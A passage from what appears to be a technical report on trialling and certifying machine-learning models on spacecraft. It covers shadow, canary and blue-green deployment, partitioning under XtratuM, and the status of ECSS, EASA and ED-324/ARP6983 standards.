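Running both models needs spare processor time. An image arrives every 500 ms, and the estimator's partition gets 200 ms of that interval. One inference takes 130 ms, so two would not fit, because they need 260 ms. If the new model processed only every third image, the two models would need 520 of the 600 ms available in each 1.5 seconds. Linux would have to give the old model priority, and a memory error in the new model could damage the old one.

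A separate partition for the trial avoids that risk. With the spare 10 ms in each frame, a 130 ms inference would take up to 90 × 13 + 130 = 1,300 ms, which is just short enough to process every third image. The integrator has to reserve this partition and its memory before launch because XtratuM cannot add one later. The trial partition needs no port to the control software, so even a badly wrong result would not affect that software.

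Data links also limit the trial. Sending every image to the ground takes a lot of bandwidth, so ECSS recommends recording a few key measurements, such as memory use, invalid outputs and how close each output came to the safety cage's limits. The software could save the full image only when the two models disagreed by more than a set amount.

Shadow deployment works less well for a controller than for an estimator because the inputs do not respond to the new controller's commands, as with the replayed data in METASAT's tests. The new controller could appear to agree well with the active one while running in the background and still make the satellite oscillate once it takes over. A better test is a simulation that responds to its commands, followed by a short trial in orbit under the safety monitor.

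ECSS describes two other methods from ordinary software. In a canary deployment, the new model handles a small share of the cases, and the share grows if the model performs well. This suits image sorting, where an error affects one picture, but it doesn't suit a single docking. In a blue-green deployment, a router sends each kind of input to whichever model handles it better. The team then has to verify the router as well.

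### Standards in preparation

The planned European space standard for this field is ECSS-E-ST-40-02C, *Machine learning software engineering, verification and validation*. ECSS's *Active Standards* list, which carries a notice from June 2026, does not include it. The general standards on dependability and software product assurance therefore still set the binding rules on architecture for projects that adopt them. They require evidence that failures cannot spread and allow both partitioning and separate hardware. To supply the missing methods, ESA, the Polish company KP Labs and Airbus are developing a verification framework that they hope will help extend the handbook and lead to an industry-wide standard.

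In aviation, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published guidance but treats rulemaking as a separate task. EASA's *Artificial Intelligence*, a notice about a research project on approving machine learning, identifies that task as RMT.0742. The guidance, EASA's *Concept Paper*, is now in its second issue and covers Level 1 and Level 2 applications. The ECSS handbook, which borrows EASA's scheme, describes Level 1 as assistance to people, Level 2 as cooperation between people and machines, and Level 3 as greater machine autonomy. A spacecraft controller that acts between ground contacts would most naturally belong to Level 3, which the *Concept Paper* does not cover.

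EASA's guidance also divides a system in a way that ECSS adopts. An "AI/ML constituent" contains the model and the software or hardware that prepares its inputs and processes its outputs. According to ECSS, engineers can generally qualify conventional parts outside the constituent independently. This makes the constituent a sensible unit to put in one partition or on one separate computer. If the code that prepares the images runs in another partition, a new model may require changes there too, and the project loses part of the benefit of updating a single partition.

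The main industry standard in preparation is called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. A joint committee of the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE has worked on the subject since 2019. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft from August to mid-September 2025. At a meeting that August, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) gave a publication target of June 2026, but EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) still lists ED-324 as under development.

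The consultation draft is titled a "process standard", so it mainly covers how to develop and approve products that use AI, rather than which computer should run them. EUROCAE's *WG-114* schedules supporting information for June 2027, along with a report on gaps in how the standard treats reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. InnoCube's controller learned this way, so spacecraft teams with similar controllers may have to wait longer for suitable guidance. In the United States, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) still describes uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence.
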